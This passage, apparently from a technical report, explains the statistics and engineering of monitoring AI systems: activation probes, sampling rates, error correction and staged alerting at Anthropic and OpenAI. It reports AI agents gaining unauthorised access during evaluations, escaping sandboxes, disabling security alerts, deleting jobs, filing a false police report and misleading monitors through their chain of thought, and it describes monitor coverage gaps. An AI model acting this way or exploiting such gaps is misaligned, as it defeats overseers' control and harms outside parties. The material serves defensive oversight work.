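Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. By the same paper's estimate, a small separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

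A probe also exposes little data while running, since it can report a score without anyone reading the text. Its main practical limitation is that someone who rents a model through an online service normally can't see the model's activations. The probe's weights also apply to only one model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe.

### Measured performance of probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

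Cunningham and colleagues built probes to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe that read every layer did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

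In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier, which then decides together with the probe. OpenAI also puts a cheap filter before a more expensive check. Anthropic tried its design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The paper compares it with three other designs:

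| Design | Computation compared with the older pair | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation used by the older pair, not of the computation used to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that using the system to check Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% to the service's computation.

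The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported for the first version to 0.05%. But the paper's comparison gives 0.073% for the older pair, which makes the drop about a third, and two intermediate designs refused even less often. The stronger results are the lower compute use and better resistance to attack. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found only one serious gap.

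Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash that might help with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because an attacker's question about a software flaw can closely resemble a defender's. They were particularly concerned with very long prompts, where a plain linear probe that averages its score over all tokens fails almost completely. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 points per token and sits in 900,000 tokens of code that score zero, the average is about 0.001, too low to notice.

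The selected probe scores ten-token windows and uses the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute that score. Because of this, short prompts were enough to train it. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
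| Plain linear probe | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

The selected probe's weighted error is close to that of the two language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The probe can therefore have an error of 2.64% while missing a quarter of multi-turn attacks, so the figure makes it look better than it would to someone mainly worried about missed attacks. It also wrongly flagged 6.71% of harmless short questions about security.

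When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined system had a lower error than either had alone, but the margins of uncertainty were wide. The study informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The study's false-alarm rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because they come from test sets on a different subject and Anthropic measured live traffic.

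### The probe effect

Measuring a program uses processor time and memory, which changes when the program's steps happen. Software engineers call this the probe effect, and it is not specific to activation probes. Suppose a bug appears only when two parts of a service write to the same file within a few milliseconds of each other. Detailed logging may delay one of the writes enough to hide the bug until the engineer turns the logging off.

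More detailed measurement tends to cause more disturbance. *LatencyPrism* (2026) reports that chip manufacturers' tools for timing individual operations often require a restart and slow a service too much for live use. Tools based on eBPF can attach to a running service with little overhead, but they collect little information about what happens inside the graphics processors that typically run AI models.

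Copying data for later review avoids most of the probe effect. The program writes a short record to a buffer, a reserved area of memory, and continues, while another process or machine does the analysis. In AgentSight, for example, the second language model works in the background. XPerf records a light trace while requests run, then replays the requests later to take detailed hardware measurements. Copying still takes some time, and if the buffer fills up, the program must either discard records or wait, which disturbs it again.

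### Checking before or after an action

Checking actions before they run can stop an unauthorised one, but it interrupts some harmless sessions and delays every session. If a check takes half a second and a session contains 40 tool calls (both invented figures), checking every call adds 20 seconds. Checking stored records adds almost no delay to the session, however long the check takes.

The later check can also use more evidence. Opening a customer database may look reasonable at step 3 and turn out to be unauthorised only when the agent sends the contents elsewhere at step 18.

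The two arrangements also behave differently when the monitor breaks down. A monitor that examines stored records can catch up once engineers repair it. If the monitor has to approve actions before the agent takes them, the company must either stop the agent or let it continue unchecked, and should decide which before a breakdown occurs.

Anthropic's classifiers check a text answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway, so the user doesn't have to wait for the complete answer to be checked. This works less well for actions, because an action such as a payment can't be taken back halfway through. A sensible compromise is to check in advance only actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and to review the rest from the records.

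### Shadow running

In shadow running, a second system receives the same inputs as the live one, but nobody uses its outputs. Anthropic ran its December 2025 trial as a shadow deployment, so it could count how many requests the new classifiers would refuse before they refused any. Before their lightweight check interrupts anyone, the operators of the hypothetical agent service could also learn that it raises about 10,000 false alarms a month.

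A shadow trial alone doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many failures the monitor missed. It also doesn't show how people would react, for instance by rewording a request after a refusal.

Shadowing a whole agent is harder than shadowing a classifier. The company has to disconnect the shadow agent from real tools, or a customer might receive the same refund twice. Once the shadow agent chooses a different step from the live one, there is no real result to give it, so the comparison is reliable only up to that point. If the shadow model is as large as the live one, shadowing doubles the computation for each session. Users' data also passes through two systems, and both need the same protection.

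### When collection fails silently

A monitor that receives no data raises no alarms, which can look just like a service with no failures. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, include silent failure among the ways that monitoring itself can break down. There are several common routes:

- Logs go missing when a buffer overflows or storage fills up. If the software discards the largest records first, it loses the longest sessions, in which an agent has had the most opportunities to go wrong.
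- An agent starts a sub-agent, a further agent that does part of the work, and nobody has set up recording for it. Even when every agent keeps a log, as in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, engineers have to join the logs to follow one request.
- An update renames a field or changes an interface, and the monitor goes on reading a field that is now empty. Zheng and colleagues argue that tracing built into agent software is especially prone to this because that software changes so often, while the operating system's interfaces are more stable.

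Partial log losses are hard to notice from the alarms. Suppose the hypothetical agent service loses the logs of 10% of its sessions at random. Its monitoring check would then find about 40 unauthorised actions a month instead of 45, but if such actions occur independently, chance alone commonly changes the monthly count by about seven. The total number of flags would fall from about 10,045 to 9,040, which is easier to see, but a month with less activity could cause the same drop.

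A heartbeat check detects a feed that has stopped completely. Each collector sends a short message at a fixed interval, and an alarm sounds if the message doesn't arrive. This shows only that the collector is running, since it can keep sending heartbeats while reading an empty field. A better check sends an artificial session through the whole chain. The session contains a known pattern that the monitor should flag, and an alarm sounds if no flag appears.

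Reconciliation compares counts from two independent sources. If the gateway counted 1,000,000 sessions last month and the log store holds 900,000, then 100,000 are missing, regardless of how many alarms went off. The same method can reveal unrecorded sub-agents. If network records contain more calls to the model than the traces do, something is calling the model without leaving a trace. A company should compare the counts separately for each software version, because a feed that fails only in a new version may barely change the total while few people use that version. Both checks can run on counts, timestamps and artificial sessions, so nobody has to read a user's conversation.

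## Choosing which interactions to examine, and how many

Even with complete records, nobody can examine every session thoroughly. In the invented agent service, the cheap check covers all 1,000,000 of the month's sessions, but a careful reading by a person or a large model costs far more and exposes whatever the user wrote. The company therefore has to choose a sample to read carefully. A larger sample makes reviewers more likely to find a failure, and how the company selects the sample determines what they can conclude about the unread sessions.

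### The chance of finding at least one failure

Suppose that a share *p* of all sessions contains a failure, and that reviewers read *n* sessions chosen at random. Each session is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That leaves:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the example, *p* is 0.00005. If the company reads 0.2% of the month's sessions, which is 2,000, the chance of seeing at least one unauthorised action is 1 − 0.99995^2000, or about 9.5%. At that pace, it would need about 30 months to reach a 95% chance.

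The sample size *n* that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in a month satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*, or 60,000 sessions. The precise answer is slightly lower, about 58,000, because reviewers never draw the same session twice. If the company reads a fraction *f* of a month's sessions and *K* of that month's sessions contain failures, the chance of finding at least one is very close to 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, which is easier to use when *K* is small.

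If reviewers read *n* random sessions and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 2,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At one million sessions a month, that would mean 1,500 failures, 30 times the actual 50.

| Sessions read | Share of the month | Chance of at least one failure | Monthly failures still possible if the sample is clean |
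|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39.5% | about 300 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 92% | about 58 |
| 58,000 | 5.8% | 95% | about 50 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise 90%, the company needs about 65,000 sessions instead of 58,000.

The rule of three also shows how to interpret a report that monitoring found nothing. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the model Mythos 5.1 in internal use found some unwanted actions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), but no overtly malicious ones. The rule gives an upper limit on the rate of overtly malicious actions, but this limit applies only to the completions Anthropic monitored and to malice the monitor would have recognised.

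Reviewers have to read many sessions to find failures by random sampling. A random sample of 58,000 sessions contains about three failures, so reviewers read nearly 20,000 sessions for each failure, compared with about 220 if they read only the sessions that the screening check flags. Random sampling is still useful because it can reveal failures that the check misses.

### Anthropic's sampling of its own traffic

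Anthropic uses its own models heavily inside the company, and an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how it monitors that use. A security blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates. The right-hand column below is calculated from each rate using the formula above.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor examines | Unwanted actions needed for a 95% chance of sampling one |
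|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

A further automated stage removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 complete agent records a week.

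The blog post and Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, both say the incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. These appear to be the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the machines to the live internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gone online. Six had led to unauthorised access, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein. That is about one run in 23,500, close to the rate in the running example.

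If only one exchange in each of the six runs had revealed the intrusion, a 0.2% sample would have had a 1.2% chance of including any of them. The real chance was probably higher, because a long run contains many exchanges and each prompt normally repeats the earlier steps, so a late exchange can reveal what happened at the start. With ten revealing exchanges in each run, the chance would be 11%, and about 60 in each would be needed to pass 50%. Even if the sample had included a revealing exchange, the monitor would still have had to recognise the intrusion.

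The risk report nevertheless relies partly on the odds of catching repeated attempts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains this reasoning as it applies to harms that Anthropic could still reverse. A model that tried to cause such harm would probably need many attempts, and many of these would fall in monitored traffic. The monitors would probably detect at least one, and Anthropic could then probably limit the damage.

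The third step uses the same formula, with *p* replaced by the chance of detecting any given attempt, which is the sampling rate multiplied by the monitor's sensitivity. At the running example's 90% sensitivity, a 95% chance of detecting at least one attempt requires 12 attempts in traffic sampled at 25% and about 1,660 at 0.2%. The argument is therefore fairly strong for coding agents but weak for the traffic where the incidents happened.

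It also assumes that the attempts are independent. A monitor that misjudges one attempt may misjudge the next hundred for the same reason, in which case a large number of attempts adds little. The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the warning signs of a serious attempt might look much like the minor misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate. The same post criticises Anthropic for not noticing open internet access in 141,006 test runs until it went back and looked. That overstates the number, since Anthropic said only that the models could have had access in those runs, but Anthropic was slow to notice. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began a targeted review.

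### Failures that cluster

Each formula so far treats every session as equally likely to fail, but real failures tend to come from a single customer, task or faulty environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and traces all four to evaluations built by the same outside partner.

The invented service might handle 100 kinds of task, with all 50 unauthorised actions occurring in one rare kind that has only 200 sessions a month. A random sample of 2,000 sessions would still have a 9.5% chance of including a failure, because that chance depends only on how many failures there are. But in about two months out of three, the sample would contain no sessions of that kind. The reviewers could then report 2,000 clean sessions without having examined the task that fails a quarter of the time.

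In stratified sampling, the company divides the sessions into groups and draws a separate sample from each. If it reads 20 sessions of every kind of task, it still reads 2,000 in total, but its chance of finding a failure rises from 9.5% to more than 99%. To estimate the overall rate, it multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of all sessions and adds the results. Here the reviewers would find about five failures among the 20 sessions from the dangerous group, a rate of 25%. That group makes up 0.02% of all sessions, so the company would correctly estimate the overall rate as 25% of 0.02%, or 0.005%.

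The gain depends on how well the groups separate dangerous sessions from safe ones. Grouping by day of the week would not help if the failures come from a particular tool. Useful groupings rely on facts the company already records, such as the tools an agent can reach, the software version, or whether a customer is new.

Reading everything from a few randomly chosen customers is much riskier. If one customer accounts for all 50 failures and the company reads every session from 5% of its customers, it has a 5% chance of finding any failure. A random 5% of sessions would have given it a 92% chance. Even a milder version of this loses information, because sessions from one customer resemble each other. When reviewers read *m* sessions from each of several customers, and ρ measures how strongly one customer's sessions resemble each other (from 0 to 1), the variance of the estimated rate grows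 by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 20 sessions per customer and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 2,000 sessions are about as informative as 690 independent ones.

The search for the fourth incident also shows the limits of targeting. Anthropic first used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

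Random sampling couldn't have replaced this search. If seven of the 481 million transcripts were affected, a random sample would have to include about 167 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the seven.

### Sampling by risk

A company can take stratification further by giving each session its own probability of review, higher for those that look risky. To make an overall estimate, it then uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each reviewed session in proportion to one divided by its probability of review. A session with a 20% chance of review counts as five sessions, and one with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000.

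Suppose the invented company reviews 20% of the sessions flagged by its screening check and 0.1% of the rest, about 3,000 in all. On average, the reviewers find nine failures among the flagged sessions and none among the others. Dividing nine by 3,000 gives a failure rate of 0.3%, which is 60 times too high because flagged sessions are overrepresented in the sample. Since the company reviews one in five flagged sessions, each failure found there should count as five. This gives 45 failures, the correct number among flagged sessions.

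Large weights make the estimate unstable. If reviewers found one failure among the unflagged sessions, it would count as 1,000, and the monthly estimate would rise from 45 to 1,045. The estimate is right on average over many months but can be badly wrong in any one of them. A company can limit this by setting a minimum probability of selection, though reviewers will then have to read more harmless sessions. No session's probability should be zero, because weighting cannot correct for sessions that have no chance of being selected.

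Sessions missing from the records that a sample is drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame, have no chance of being selected, whatever the company intends. For a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic drew Claude conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, who are mostly businesses and developers. The pilot therefore can't show how businesses use Claude, however many conversations it includes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a more damaging gap, in which an agent outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and without a record of what the agent did, they can't confirm Anthropic's belief that the deletion was a mistake.

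### Keeping a record after its outcome is known

The company can choose sessions by what it knows at the start or by the result of a quick check. It can also wait until a session ends before deciding whether to keep the full trace. Engineers call this tail-based sampling. The software holds every trace temporarily, keeps those from sessions that ended in an error, a deletion or a complaint, and discards most of the rest.

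If the invented service kept every flagged trace and a random 1% of the others, it would store about 20,000 traces a month, taking up 92 gigabytes instead of 4.6 terabytes. The total would probably be higher than 92 gigabytes because sessions that go wrong are often long. Engineers need the random 1% because without ordinary sessions for comparison, they can't tell whether a pattern in the failed sessions is unusual.

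Unflagged traces can be examined only until the waiting time ends. If the software deletes them after one week and a customer complains after three, the trace is gone. Longer storage helps but leaves private material exposed for longer. According to the same blog post, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Customers who have opted out of storage would lose that option.

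Stored records also let a company check a period when its monitoring had failed. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the outside workers who rate Claude's answers used Anthropic's models without the usual classifiers for biological risks, because of a setting that also stopped the software from recording what they would have flagged. The traffic came to about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate test attacks, it flagged 62, none of which showed evidence of worrying misuse.

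### Auditing the sessions that nobody flagged

A team that reads only flagged sessions learns the check's precision but nothing about its sensitivity. In the running example, the reviewers could confirm all 45 unauthorised actions in the flagged sessions and still not know whether the check had missed five or 500. To find out, they need to read a random sample of the roughly 990,000 unflagged sessions.

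If the company audits 5% of these sessions, about 49,500, its chance of finding any of the five missed failures is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A clean result is therefore likely, but by the earlier formula it is compatible with up to 58 missed failures in the month. With 58 missed, the check would have found 45 of 103 failures, a sensitivity of 44% instead of 90%.

Repeating the audit each month improves the odds of finding a failure that the check missed. The check misses about 60 failures a year, and a monthly 5% audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But over that year the reviewers will have read almost 600,000 harmless sessions, so the company has a strong privacy reason to let software do most of the reading.

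Part of the audit can also target sessions where the check is most likely to have missed a failure, such as those that scored just below the threshold, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling. The rest should be purely random, because a failure the check can't recognise may score very low, and then only a random draw will reach it.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If software reads the sessions, its mistakes distort the estimated failure rate. In the running example, the automated check flags about 1% of sessions, but the true failure rate is 0.005%. Someone who took the flagged share as the failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of 200.

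Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the cheap check's specificity is 99%. The flagged share consists of real failures that the judge catches and harmless sessions that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

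*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The check flags 1.00445% of sessions. Correcting that rate for 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives 0.0000445/0.89 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The correction is exact here because the example supplies the exact error rates.

A real company has to estimate them, and for rare failures a small error in the estimates makes the result useless. If the company estimates the specificity at 98.95% instead of 99%, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about −0.05%, which is impossible. If it estimates 99.05%, the calculation gives about 611 failures a month instead of 50. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 15 million reliably labelled harmless sessions, or 15 months of the service's entire traffic.

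The correction is much safer for common problems. If 5% of sessions contain some lesser fault and a judge with the same error rates looks for it, using 98.95% instead of 99% for the specificity changes the estimate only from 5% to 4.95%. When failures are rare, the company does better to have people check a sample of the flagged sessions and audit the unflagged ones separately, since that doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate so precisely.

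### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's errors without separate estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. A machine labels every session, people label a small random sample of the same sessions, and the differences between the two sets of labels show how far the machine is off:

estimate = average machine label over all sessions + average of (human label − machine label) over the sessions that people read

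A label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a harmless session. The lesser fault affects 5% of sessions, but the machine flags 5.45% of them. People read 1,000 sessions and on average find five faults that the machine missed and 9.5 false alarms. The correction is therefore (5 − 9.5) / 1,000, or −0.45 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 5%.

If people labelled 1,000 sessions, their labels alone would give a margin of error of about ±1.35 percentage points. Adding the machine labels reduces it to about ±0.75. Without the machine labels, people would have to read about 3,300 sessions to reach the same precision.

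Machine labels help only if the differences between machine and human labels vary less than the human labels do. For the serious unauthorised actions, the differences vary far more because false alarms far outnumber failures, so the basic method would have about 200 times the variance of human labels alone. Analysts can reduce the weight of the machine labels, to zero if necessary, but this only keeps the estimate from getting worse. For failures this rare, it is more useful to concentrate human review on flagged sessions and weight each reviewed session by the inverse of its probability of selection.

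The method also treats the human label as the truth, so it can't correct for people who are wrong or who disagree.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
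|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs, so the two are not quite comparable. Some users appear in more than one row.

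Even a tiny percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI warns that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. It published no sensitivity or false-alarm rate with them, so outsiders can't apply the correction themselves, but hypothetical rates show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged by a detector with 80% sensitivity. If the detector wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users, the true share is about 0.125%, or a million people. If it wrongly flags 0.10%, which is one more in every 2,000 of those users, the true share is about 0.063%, or 500,000 people.

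The choice of unit also matters. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. Someone who sends 100 messages a week then has a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake, which is higher than the estimate for psychosis and mania. Judging messages one at a time can also miss people, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages, according to a later OpenAI post.

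Human labels help to check a detector, but they are uncertain too. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's answers to distressed users were desirable agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They might agree more or less often about whether a user is in distress.

Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. On the mental-health set, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and didn't weight them to match ordinary use. They are therefore good for comparing two models but, as OpenAI points out, don't show how often ChatGPT fails in real traffic. OpenAI estimates that the update cut undesirable answers in real mental-health conversations by 65%.

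OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and tools, and says that future figures may not be comparable with these. A company that changes its detectors can keep a fixed sample of old conversations, with users' permission, and run each new detector on it. If the new detector flags twice as many of those conversations as the old one did, a doubling in the share of live conversations flagged may be due entirely to the new detector.

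## Turning signals into alarms that people can act on

An alarm helps only if it reaches someone who has the time to investigate it and the authority to act. In the running example, the fast check flags about 10,000 sessions a month, or 335 a day. If each took half an hour to read, the company would need about 36 full-time reviewers to find 45 unauthorised actions. Staged review reduces this work. A fast check screens nearly everything and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough checks, so people read only the few that remain.

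### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI monitors its own models for misalignment, which here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four numbered layers followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains what each layer does:

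- **Layer 0:** Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI sets them for high sensitivity and accepts the false alarms. It is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they don't flag.
- **Layer 1:** A model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
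- **Layer 2:** An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the first agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other measurements before deciding whether to alert a person.

Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator, one for security and one for alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. This separation should keep research material out of the emergency queue.

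According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, traffic from training the most advanced models and from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1. The reviewer runs every time an agent finishes a turn or condenses its record of earlier steps to free up space for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would limit the detection delay for an agent that works for hours within one turn.

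For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, the system covers every training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal settings where they use tools. Coverage had been the weak point in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began in evaluations where the misalignment monitors were switched off. In a later replay of the attack, the October system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

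Reading so much takes considerable computing power. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports OpenAI's estimate from August that staged monitoring adds about 20% to the computation of the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot with the workload. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its weapons classifiers, which check single exchanges rather than reconstructing an agent's whole history.

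### Response times, findings and working hours

OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI chose to publish this one success, but it has not published the detection rates that would show how typical it is.

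Other findings from internal traffic are less dramatic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had found that its coding agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, but had seen no sabotage or scheming. Similarly, when a Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, as Diario TI reports in a comparison of the three companies.

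Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the monitor is for. If an overeager agent deletes the wrong files, the alert is a false alarm to a team looking for hostile intent, but the owner of the files would count it as a real failure. A company has to decide what counts as a false alarm before it can measure the monitor's precision.

The most important limit on OpenAI's system is that only frontier training has round-the-clock paging, because false alarms prevent the company from keeping it on for every workload. Alerts for other traffic reach people only in working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic, although the monitors still run.

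If staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, an alarm raised at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average, and one raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday waits 63 hours. Cutting the software's delay from 15 minutes to five would make almost no difference for this team.

OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. The system would fail safe when people were asleep or busy, but each false alarm that nobody answered would pause harmless work.

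For customers, OpenAI uses a different version of the system, which covers tool-using work by models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause the conversation and alert business customers directly, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. This keeps OpenAI's staff out of customers' data and lets people who know what the agent was supposed to do decide how to respond, but it works only if the customer has someone watching for alerts.

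### Reviewing sessions after they end

The system that OpenAI announced in March 2026 was simpler. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of internal coding sessions, and people were to review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The model began reading only once the agent had handed control back to the user, so if an agent made a mistake in the first minute of a six-hour task, nobody would hear of it for about six hours.

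OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of this traffic. METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that studies how to control AI systems, later tested the version in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found.

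Anthropic also reviews records of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. According to Diario TI, METR noted in October that human review lagged by days. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

Delays like these matter less when the aim is to find patterns or when the harm can be undone.

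### What a second stage does to precision

In the running example, suppose that a reviewing model reads every session flagged by the cheap check, and that this reviewer also has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. It receives 45 real failures and about 10,000 harmless sessions. It keeps 90% of the first group and 1% of the second:

| Sessions | Real failures | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
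| All | 50 | 999,950 | 0.005% |
| Flagged by the cheap check | 45 | about 10,000 | 0.45% |
| Also flagged by the reviewer | about 40 | about 100 | 29% |

People now have about 140 cases a month to examine instead of 10,000, and more than one in four is a real failure. Total sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, because the reviewer dismisses four or five of the failures that the first check found.

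Multiplying the rates in this way assumes that the two stages err independently. This is doubtful, because a harmless session that triggers one monitor will often trigger another. For example, a security engineer testing the company's own defences may well trigger both.

The assumption matters much more for false alarms than for missed failures. Total sensitivity would be between 80%, if the reviewer missed five different failures from the first stage, and 90%, if it missed the same five and so kept all 45 that it received. But if the reviewer wrongly flagged the same 1% of harmless sessions as the first stage, it would remove no false alarms, and precision would stay at 0.45%. If it wrongly kept only 10% of the harmless sessions it received, people would still get about 1,000 false alarms a month, and precision would be 3.9%. The company therefore needs to measure the reviewer's error rates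 on sessions that the first stage has flagged, because its error rates on ordinary sessions may be much lower.

Shared blind spots also undermine the random sample of unflagged traffic. If the reviewer misses the same kind of failure as the first stage, the review will find none of those failures, no matter how long the company keeps sampling.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such components. Components built on different models can also fail together if they read the same evidence. Diario TI reports that, in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. This suggests that a plausible justification in the chain of thought can mislead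 a monitor, and every stage that reads it may share the weakness. OpenAI's comparison with network records is valuable partly because those records don't depend on the agent's explanation.

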